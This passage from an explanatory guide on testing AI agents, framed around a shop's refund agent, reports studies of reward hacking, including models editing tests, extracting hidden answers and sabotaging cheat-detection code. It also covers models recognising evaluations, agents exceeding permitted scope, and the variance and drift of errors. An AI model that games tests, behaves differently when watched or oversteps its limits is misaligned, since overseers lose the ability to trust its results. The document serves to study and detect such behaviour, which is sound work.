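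More varied training usually helps. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. In a maze game, though, agents kept heading for the usual corner until training varied the goal's position over quite a large area. Nobody can say in advance how much variety a new task needs.

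The refund agent could go wrong in the same way even if the shop stopped using ratings. Suppose the engineers retrained it on staff decisions that were all correct, from a period when every honest customer attached a photograph and no fraudster did. The agent could match every decision by paying whenever there was a photograph, and it would then pay fraudsters as soon as they began to send photographs too.

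### How far a learned exploit can spread

A system that learns to cheat on one task may behave worse on others. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do harmful things it had not been rewarded for. When they asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

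Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. An operator who tested it only in conversation would have judged it safe. The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and gave the model the information about cheating, so the effect may be rarer in ordinary training.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. An operator therefore can't safely assume that a system which cheats in one place will cheat everywhere, and has to test it on the kinds of work it really does.

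### Comparing the proxy with an independent measure

The easiest check is to compare the proxy with a measure that training hasn't used. The shop's audit already provides one. Approving eight late claims a day raises wrong decisions from 20 a day to 28, so the auditors should find about 20 a week instead of 14. A difference that size in one week could easily be chance. Over four weeks the expected totals are 78 and 56, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance. If ratings have risen over the same weeks, the agent is probably exploiting the ratings.

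The shop can get an answer sooner by checking the ratings of decisions that auditors have already judged. If claims that the agent wrongly paid average 4.8 stars and claims that it rightly refused average 1.9, the ratings reward the wrong decision. The shop could have found this out from old staff decisions before it trained an agent on ratings.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to seven AI agents building statistical models. The agents tried to improve their predictions on a public test set, and the researchers kept back a hidden one. Each task contained an optional shortcut that worked only on the public set. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. In tasks where agents predicted a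 number, the typical error was larger on the hidden set than on the public set by a median of 1.005 for the hacked runs and 0.012 for the others.

The size of the gap matters, however, because a small one proves little. About 70% of the runs that the judges cleared also did slightly worse on the hidden data. Picking the version with the best public score partly selects for luck, which doesn't carry over to the hidden data.

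The independent measure may also share the proxy's flaw, as OpenAI's user trial did. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If the shop's auditors read only the agent's summary of each claim, they may approve summaries because they are persuasive, so they should check the order record.

Cheating can corrupt the measure itself. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the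 model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another it put code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
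| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't treat any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the suspect runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The shop would have the same problem if it dropped every claim with a suspicious rating from its audit, because those are the claims it needs to examine.

### Testing where proxy and goal diverge

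A deliberate test can create situations in which the proxy and the goal lead to different decisions, whereas an audit finds only those that happen to come up. Langosco and colleagues created such a situation by moving the coin. A test of the refund agent would use claims that the policy forbids it to pay, from customers who would reward it for paying.

The engineers write 600 test claims in three groups: valid ones, ones made too late, and ones for goods the customer has plainly used, which the policy excludes. In half of each group the customer mentions leaving a review. Otherwise the two halves are identical. The agent pays these numbers out of each 100:

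| Type of claim | Review mentioned | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98 | 98 |
| Too late | 95 | 94 |
| Used goods | 58 | 12 |

The agent pays late claims whether or not the customer mentions a review, so on that evidence alone it might just be ignoring the deadline. The claims for used goods show that the problem is wider. A customer who mentions a review is nearly five times as likely to get money he isn't owed. If five such customers write in each day, the shop makes about two extra wrong payments a day, which would hardly show up in the audit. But anybody can mention a review in a claim, so the shop now has to worry about a sudden increase in such claims.

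This kind of test covers only the differences that someone thought of. The agent may also favour long messages or regular customers, and the table would not show it. Varying one thing at a time can also miss cases where the agent responds only to a combination. The engineers can get ideas for further tests by looking at what the wrongly paid claims in the audit have in common.

### Setting tasks that cannot be solved honestly

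If nobody can succeed at a task honestly, any success is evidence of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A program could then pass only by violating the instructions, which the agents had been told to follow. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set drawn from repairs to real software, and 2.9% in a set of shorter, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special code for the exact case in the test, or returned an object that counted as equal to any answer.

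The shop can test the agent with claims whose order record is missing. The agent can't determine the purchase date, so it should pass the claim to staff. If it writes down a date and pays, it has made the date up.

Test results depend strongly on the instructions. On one set of problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report any flawed tests. On a harder set, a formal way to ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Milder warnings have been less effective. Prasad and colleagues' instruction to avoid invalid shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and one model cheated more often with it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that a similar warning cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate on impossible computer-use tasks from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 24.0%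 to 31.6%. The shop should therefore test the agent with the same instructions and the same option to ask for human help that it has in live use, and repeat the tests when either changes.

Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models, but models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An agent that is honest when honest work succeeds may therefore cheat when it doesn't. Some tasks meant to be impossible are also still possible. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one group of altered tasks because either the original solution or no change at all still passed.

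These studies use different tasks and different definitions of cheating, so averaging their rates makes no sense. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting a rate state what counts as one case, whether the system could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, how the testers decided what was cheating, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. The last point is particularly useful to the shop. If the shop hides ratings from the agent and the used-goods payments continue, the habit no longer depends on the prompt that first encouraged it. Changing the reward to remove the habit is a separate task.

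### Reading the highest-scoring runs

Exploits tend to appear among the highest-scoring results, because training favours them. Anyone watching the boat-race agent's best run would have seen the problem within a minute. The shop can look for ratings that are unusually high for the type of claim, such as five stars on a late claim, and have staff read those claims. Sorting by rating alone isn't enough, because thousands of properly handled claims also have five stars. Staff should also read some random claims for comparison, or they may mistake the agent's ordinary habits for exploits.

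The agent's written reasoning can help readers, but it can also persuade them to accept an exploit. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The refund agent might write that an exception would preserve the customer's goodwill, which sounds sensible in a single case but not when the same sentence appears in every late claim. Readers should decide what the policy required before they read the agent's reasons.

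Another AI model can read more runs than any staff could, but it will miss some cheating. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating attempts on the short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the repairs to real software. A software repair run that the monitor has passed may well still contain a cheat.

### When the model recognises a test

All the tests above assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment while it worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. Transformer reports that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, expressed much more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

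After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra's result is hard to interpret because it would have scored the same whether it had learned to respect its limits or respected them mainly when a task looked like a test. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning may not show which explanation is right.

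METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught other misbehaviour and the company had reported it. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR said it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. This leaves an evaluator unable to take comfort in either result, so it is better to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use.

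The shop can do this fairly easily by building test claims from real ones and comparing the agent's decisions on them with its decisions on live claims of the same type from the audit. The test claims should come from real ones because an agent might treat a customer differently if the account is only an hour old. If the agent pays 10% of late claims in tests and 95% in live use, something in the tests is letting it recognize them. With eight late claims a day and an audit of one decision in ten, the auditors see about 24 a month, which is enough to tell 10% from 95%, but not 85% from 95%. The shop has nothing to compare its tests with for situations that hardly ever arise in live use.

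## Measuring how erratic the system is

The refund agent approves nearly every late claim on every rerun, so that failure is consistent. Other mistakes appear on some runs and not on others. If an engineer reruns a claim the agent got wrong and it comes out right, the engineer learns that the agent is erratic, but not how much of the shop's loss comes from the variation. That share affects the choice of repair, because some remedies work only on errors that vary.

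### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, but runs can still differ because computers round their arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and outcomes still varied.

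A small change to the input can change the system's choice in the same way. For example, the customer may write "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", or a database may return the same fields in a different order.

Unfamiliar inputs make both problems worse, because training has given the model no strong preference among the possible answers. A model can also lack a settled answer to a question it understands. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected, and its choice flipped on almost every run. They picked this example because it was among the most variable in the set.

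Errors can compound over a long run. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, only about 61% of 50-step runs will be free of error. Two runs that differ at the third step may be working on different problems by the thirtieth. (Performance may also decline steadily over a long run, which is a separate failure.)

A system that keeps learning has two further sources of variation, the first of which is exploration. A system that learns from reward has to try actions other than the one it currently rates best to find out whether they are better. If the refund agent did this on 1% of claims, ten customers a day would get a decision that the agent rated second-best.

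The second is unstable updates. Suppose the agent approves e percentage points too many claims, and each weekly update corrects this by s times e. The error the following week is then

e′ = (1 − s)e

With s at 0.5, an error of 10 points halves every week. With s at 1.8, the error goes from 10 to −8 to 6.4, so the agent is too generous one week and too strict the next, but the error eventually dies out. With s at 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5 and keeps growing. A real update changes a huge number of weights at once, and nobody knows s. Still, the usual precaution of taking smaller steps, each based on more data, follows from the same arithmetic.

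Even an update that leaves the error rate unchanged can change individual decisions. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier research in which training with different random seeds produced models with identical accuracy that disagreed on 70% of individual predictions. The shop's exposure is smaller, because two weekly versions that are each wrong on 2% of claims can disagree on at most 4%, or 40 claims a day. The audit would show a 2% error rate in both weeks, even though some customers would have received a different answer a week earlier.

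### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide a system's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average outcome and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual outcomes scatter around that average. With squared distances,

error = bias² + variance

Textbooks usually apply this to a model that someone retrains many times. Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and run it repeatedly on the same question. They define error-incoherence, over a set of questions, as

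error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The measure is 0 if the system makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs. The paper's main results use a version based on the KL divergence, but the squared-error version gave similar results and is easier to calculate by hand.

Suppose the agent can refuse a claim, refund it in full, refund it in part, or pass it to staff, and the policy requires a refusal. We can write the right outcome as (1, 0, 0, 0) and each run as a similar list with a 1 for the option it chose. Here are three ways that ten runs might turn out:

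| Ten runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All refund in full | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Four refuse, two choose each other option | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| None refuse; the others split 4-3-3 | (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the average is 1 away from the right answer in two places, so bias² is 1² + 1² = 2, and the runs don't vary. In the second, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The squared distance from the average is 0.48 for each of the four correct runs and 0.88 for each of the six wrong ones, which gives a mean of 0.72. The agent in the third row is as wrong as the one in the first, but less predictably.

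To combine claims, we add up the variances, add up the errors, and divide the first total by the second. The first two rows together give 0.72 / 3.2 = 0.225, which is less than the average of 0 and 0.6 because the consistent mistake contributes more error.

The calculation is simpler when an outcome can only be right or wrong. If a share p of the runs on one case is right, then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and their sum is 1 − p. Error-incoherence for that case is therefore p.

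### The effects of longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as a model's wish to survive. They ran each question at least 30 times, which gave stable averages over a whole test but not necessarily for any single question. An operator checking one important claim may need more runs.

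Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Some of this reflects difficulty, since models reason longer about harder questions. To control for this, the researchers divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives models more opportunity to catch mistakes. They couldn't check this in the commercial models, whose makers don't publish how the budgets work.

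Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error).

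### Combining several runs

Ensembling, which means running the system several times and combining the results, can reduce variation. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the claim that split 4-2-2-2, averaging ten runs would cut variance from 0.72 to 0.072 but leave bias² at 0.48.

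The shop can't average a refund and a refusal, so it would take a majority vote. A majority of five independent runs is right 94% of the time if each run has an 80% chance of being right, but only 6% of the time if each has a 20% chance. Voting therefore makes errors more likely on claims that the agent usually gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues point out that different models often share training data and make correlated mistakes, so using several may help less than hoped.

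Hägele and colleagues consider ensembling impractical for agents that act in the world, because it is usually impossible to undo an action and try again. The shop can use it, though, because its agent can decide a claim five times before any money is paid.

### Whether future failures will look like accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that advanced systems working on complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their blog post imagines an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't conclude that such systems are safe, and they think the finding makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

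In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong user RobertM disputed the inference. He pointed out that a ratio doesn't show how large the quantities are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent", but it hardly ever fails. He also thought the paper overstated its results on model size. In the Gemma3 family, for example, error-incoherence on one test fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest.

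Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that two of its three settings showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. However, one of those settings is the experiment with small networks. The other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The third setting, which used real language models, gave the mixed result. He put more weight on task length, where the relationship was very robust, and that part of the paper does look much stronger.

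He also apologised for the blog post, which he called sloppy in parts, and revised it. In another reply to RobertM's critique, a member of the paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the current paper uses "error-incoherence".

Even the result on length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of a question's options, while a long one can support more. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was tested. The experiments don't rule this out. Which explanation is right matters little to an operator, because an unusually long run is a warning sign either way. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure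 modes* (2026) objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies, an objection that matters more to anyone who has to repair them.

We can learn only a limited amount about wrong goals from these results, because the tasks had clear right answers and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously flawed objective. They worry that bias from a flawed objective would come to dominate as models improve. The refund agent's consistent mistakes on late claims fit that expectation.

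Second, a system can pursue a wrong goal deliberately but rarely. When an outcome is either right or wrong, error-incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that falsifies an order date in one run out of twenty to justify a refund therefore scores 0.95, the same as an agent that picks the wrong date by accident equally often. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive system would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve its own aim, but this holds only if the system acts on that aim nearly every time. He also argues that bad behaviour is less dangerous if it isn't consistent across runs, which is reasonable when the harm needs many runs to work together, but not when a single run can do the damage.

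The evidence supports expecting less consistent errors on longer tasks. It doesn't establish that wrong goals will be a minor cause of failure.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues used a broader set of twelve measures in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they used from GAIA require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, including refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times.

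| Group | What it measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between runs in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost | Outcomes varied in all models; the order of actions varied more than the kinds |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of data format, and rewording | Most models coped with the first two; rewording still caused trouble for many |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
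| Safety | How often runs obey set constraints, and the severity of violations | Recent models broke fewer constraints; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both.

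Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task. These results come from only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and AI judges assessed the safety violations. Running the models at a temperature of zero may also have made them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

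The formula for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of ten scores 0, and one that succeeds in nine scores 0.8² = 0.64. An agent that fails all ten scores 1, the same as one that never fails. A system can be consistently wrong, as the refund agent is about late claims, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score beside it. Consistency and error-incoherence also answer different questions:

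| Right runs out of ten | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | No error to divide |

At nine out of ten, the runs mostly agree, but most of the small error that remains comes from variation.

The consistency score is too high on average when it is calculated from few runs. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the expected score from K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

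Rabanser and colleagues argue that even a highly capable agent's reliability needs to be measured separately, unless its accuracy is perfect. If an agent always fails on kettle claims, the shop can hand all of those claims to staff, but it has no such remedy for an agent that fails equally often on random claims. However, anyone who discovers a consistent failure can exploit it repeatedly.

### Testing the refund agent

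The shop can adapt these methods. The engineers choose 200 real claims on which two members of staff agree about the right decision. They set up the agent as they would to rerun a failed claim, with payments switched off, and leave the temperature at its live setting. They then run every claim ten times and count each run as right or wrong:

| Right runs | Claims | Total bias² | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
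| 10 of 10 | 188 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 of 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 of 10 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 4.05 | 1.45 |

The total error is 5.5 out of 200, or 2.75%, close to the 2.8% in live use. Outcome consistency is high, at 0.97, but error-incoherence is 1.45 / 5.5 = 0.26, so about three quarters of the error is consistent.

If these success rates are accurate, taking a majority vote of five runs would lower the error rate only from 2.75% to 2.5%. It would correct the occasional errors on claims that the agent usually gets right, but wouldn't help with the other seven. The shop would do better to act only when all five runs agree and pass the rest to staff. Staff would then have 29 claims a day to decide, and if they decide them correctly, the error rate falls to about 1.6%. Nearly all the remaining errors come from the three claims that the agent gets wrong every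 time, which require the tests for a wrong objective.

After each weekly update, the engineers can run the old and new versions ten times each on the same claims. If the old version gets a claim right every time and the new one gets it wrong every time, the update changed the decision, but neither version is erratic on that claim.

Next they reword the claims. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. Someone at the shop should check that every version keeps all the facts, because losing one, such as the purchase date, can change the right decision. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 2.75% on the original claims to 5.5% on the reworded ones. The robustness score is the accuracy after rewording divided by the accuracy before, or 94.5 / 97.25 = 0.97. The score stays close to 1 even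 though the error rate has doubled, so for an agent that is already very accurate, the change in the error rate is more informative than the ratio.

Dishonest customers can also exploit the agent's sensitivity to wording. If the agent wrongly pays a claim on one attempt in ten, someone who rewords and resubmits it has about a 41% chance of being paid within five attempts. The tests should therefore include repeated claims for the same order.

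The third step is to make the agent's tools fail. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, most often timeouts, server errors or rate-limit refusals. But their published procedure then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in a lasting fault. This may partly explain why most models did so well. The shop should also test lasting faults, such as an order database that stays down for an hour.

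The engineers should add a fault that the existing procedure doesn't simulate, in which a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that assumes the refund failed may pay it again. The engineers should count the money that would have left the account, because the decision to refund may be right both times.

Finally, they ask the agent after each decision how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compare the answers with the outcomes. The 2,000 runs from the first step might give:

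| Stated confidence | Average | Runs | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 96 | 1,700 | 34 | 98% |
| 70 to 89 | 80 | 250 | 13 | 95% |
| Below 70 | 55 | 50 | 8 | 84% |

The agent is slightly underconfident, especially at the lower levels, but its calibration score is about 0.96 out of 1. Its confidence is less useful for finding mistakes, because 34 of the 55 wrong decisions are in the highest confidence group. This would be expected if the agent had learned a wrong objective, since it would have no reason to give low confidence to a decision that serves that objective. If the shop sent staff every decision with confidence below 90, they would receive 150 claims a day and catch 38% of the errors. Sending staff only the claims where five runs disagree would catch 43% with just 29 handovers, but the agent would have to process every claim five times.

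## Tracing a gradual decline to its cause

Suppose the shop corrects the late-claims problem in the spring, but the agent gets slowly worse over the rest of the year. The auditors check about 3,000 decisions a month. They found 60 wrong ones in January and 120 in December, a rise from 2% to 4% that is too large to be chance. Perhaps the claims have changed and the agent hasn't kept up, or perhaps the agent has got worse at claims it used to handle well. The audit looks the same either way. Going back to January's version would help if the agent has got worse at familiar claims, but could make things worse if the claims have changed.

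Systems also decline on different time scales. Errors can build up within a single run, stored notes can become less reliable over many sessions, and customers, model weights and suppliers can change over many months. We can infer little about one time scale from evidence about another. For example, an agent that starts afresh on each claim may build up errors during long claims but still perform as well in December as it did in January.

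### Changes in the world

Let X be everything the agent sees when it decides a claim, and Y the right decision. The probability of each combination of the two is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

where P(Y | X) is the probability of each right decision given what the agent sees. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how clinical models degrade, distinguish three kinds of drift by which of these terms changes:

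| Kind of drift | Changes | Stays the same | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | Electronics grow from 10% to 40% of claims under the same policy |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | The share of valid claims falls from 80% to 40%, but valid and invalid claims each look as they did before |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X) | The shop cuts its deadline from 30 days to 14, so a claim made on day 20 is now invalid |

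Covariate shift raises the error rate only if the agent is worse at the claims that become more common. Label shift can raise it even when the agent is as accurate as before on each type of claim. If an agent misjudges 1% of valid claims and 6% of invalid ones, its overall error rate is 2% when 80% of claims are valid and 4% when 40% are.

Label shift also changes the right decision on doubtful claims. Suppose 10% of valid claims and 40% of invalid ones arrive without a photograph. When 80% of all claims are valid, a claim without a photograph has a 50% chance of being valid. If the share of valid claims falls to 40%, that chance drops to 14%, and an agent that learned to approve such claims will now approve too many invalid ones.

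The kind of drift depends partly on the information the agent receives. Suppose "the lid won't open" described a fault in the old kettle but describes a child lock on the new one. If claims omit the model number, the same words now call for a different decision, which is concept shift. If claims include it, the new number is just an unfamiliar input, which is covariate shift and probably easier to fix.

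Some drift hardly affects the usual measures. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A doctor using the models to decide whom to see first would not have noticed, but one who treated everybody above a fixed level of risk would have treated the wrong number of people.

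### How fast models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard types of model on 32 sets of data about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They picked random dates in the past, trained a model on the year before each date, and tested it on data from up to several years later. They then calculated

relative error = error at age t / error when new

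where error means the average squared error. The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although the researchers had chosen only data without abrupt changes. Some models lasted a year and then failed quickly. Others stayed good on average while their individual predictions became much more variable.

The errors of some hospital and weather models stayed nearly constant for several years, even though the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a good first year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that operators can't use data drift alone to decide when to retrain, and that the true causes of ageing lie in the models.

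Their advice about retraining is sound, but their explanation goes too far. A frozen model's expected error stays the same if the distribution of its data does, so something in the data must have changed, even if nobody could see it on a chart. Models differ in how sensitive they are to the change. The 91% figure is also only the share of combinations that got worse, and doesn't measure how much worse they got.

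The size of the decline varies widely between tasks. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured it for GPT-2, an early language model, on eight tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They kept each test set fixed and varied the period of the training data, because later test data might be harder. Over five years, a classifier that guessed American politicians' parties from their tweets lost as much as 40 points of F1, an accuracy score out of 100. One that guessed star ratings from Yelp reviews lost as little as one point. The political task had a large label shift, with Republican tweets outnumbering Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse by 2020.

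Researchers have tried to prepare models for data that doesn't exist yet. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested several methods on news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs. One method assumes that the weights will keep moving in the direction they have been moving:

predicted weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights)

where α sets how far ahead to go. The best α was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so a step backwards would have done better than a step forwards. Averaging several past versions usually did worse than using the latest one. Shrinking all the latest weights a little helped on the news tasks but not on most others, and no method consistently beat the latest model. The models had at most 770 million parameters, but the main obstacle applies at any size, since past data doesn't determine how the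 world will change. The shop can't train its agent in advance for next year's claims and has to watch for changes as they come.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Updates meant to keep a system current can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old material as it learns new material. The model uses the same weights for many decisions, so a change that improves one can worsen another, and training won't correct the damage unless the old cases come up again. If nobody returns a ski jacket between April and October, 30 weekly updates may make the agent worse at handling ski jacket returns. Guan and colleagues warn that in medicine forgetting can affect rare conditions and particular groups of patients, which an overall accuracy figure may not reveal.

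The severity of forgetting varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier studies that measured it on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Fernando and colleagues found a drop of about 2%, while Luo and colleagues found one of about 10%. The paper also cites Kotha and colleagues, who found that training had skewed how their models inferred which task they faced, without erasing the old skill. In such cases the skill may be recoverable.

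How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, for the same gain on the new task. Models forgot more the further they moved from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning also made a three-billion-parameter model forget more, though the model learned the new task faster. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large pretrained robot models learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, with little forgetting and no special precautions. The refund agent learns from ratings, a form of reward, so its engineers shouldn't assume that it has forgotten much.

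Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model (one with no hidden layers) or worse, even though the tasks hadn't become harder.

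In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 types of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. The task gets harder as types are added, so the researchers compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same types. The older network was better at first, fell behind after 40 types, and was 5% less accurate by the end.

The problem also appeared without any change in the task. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk on a floor with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. Most units in its network had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any input, and the weights had grown steadily. A dormant unit contributes little to the output, so training has little effect on it. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the problem by penalising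 large weights and continually resetting a few little-used units to random values.

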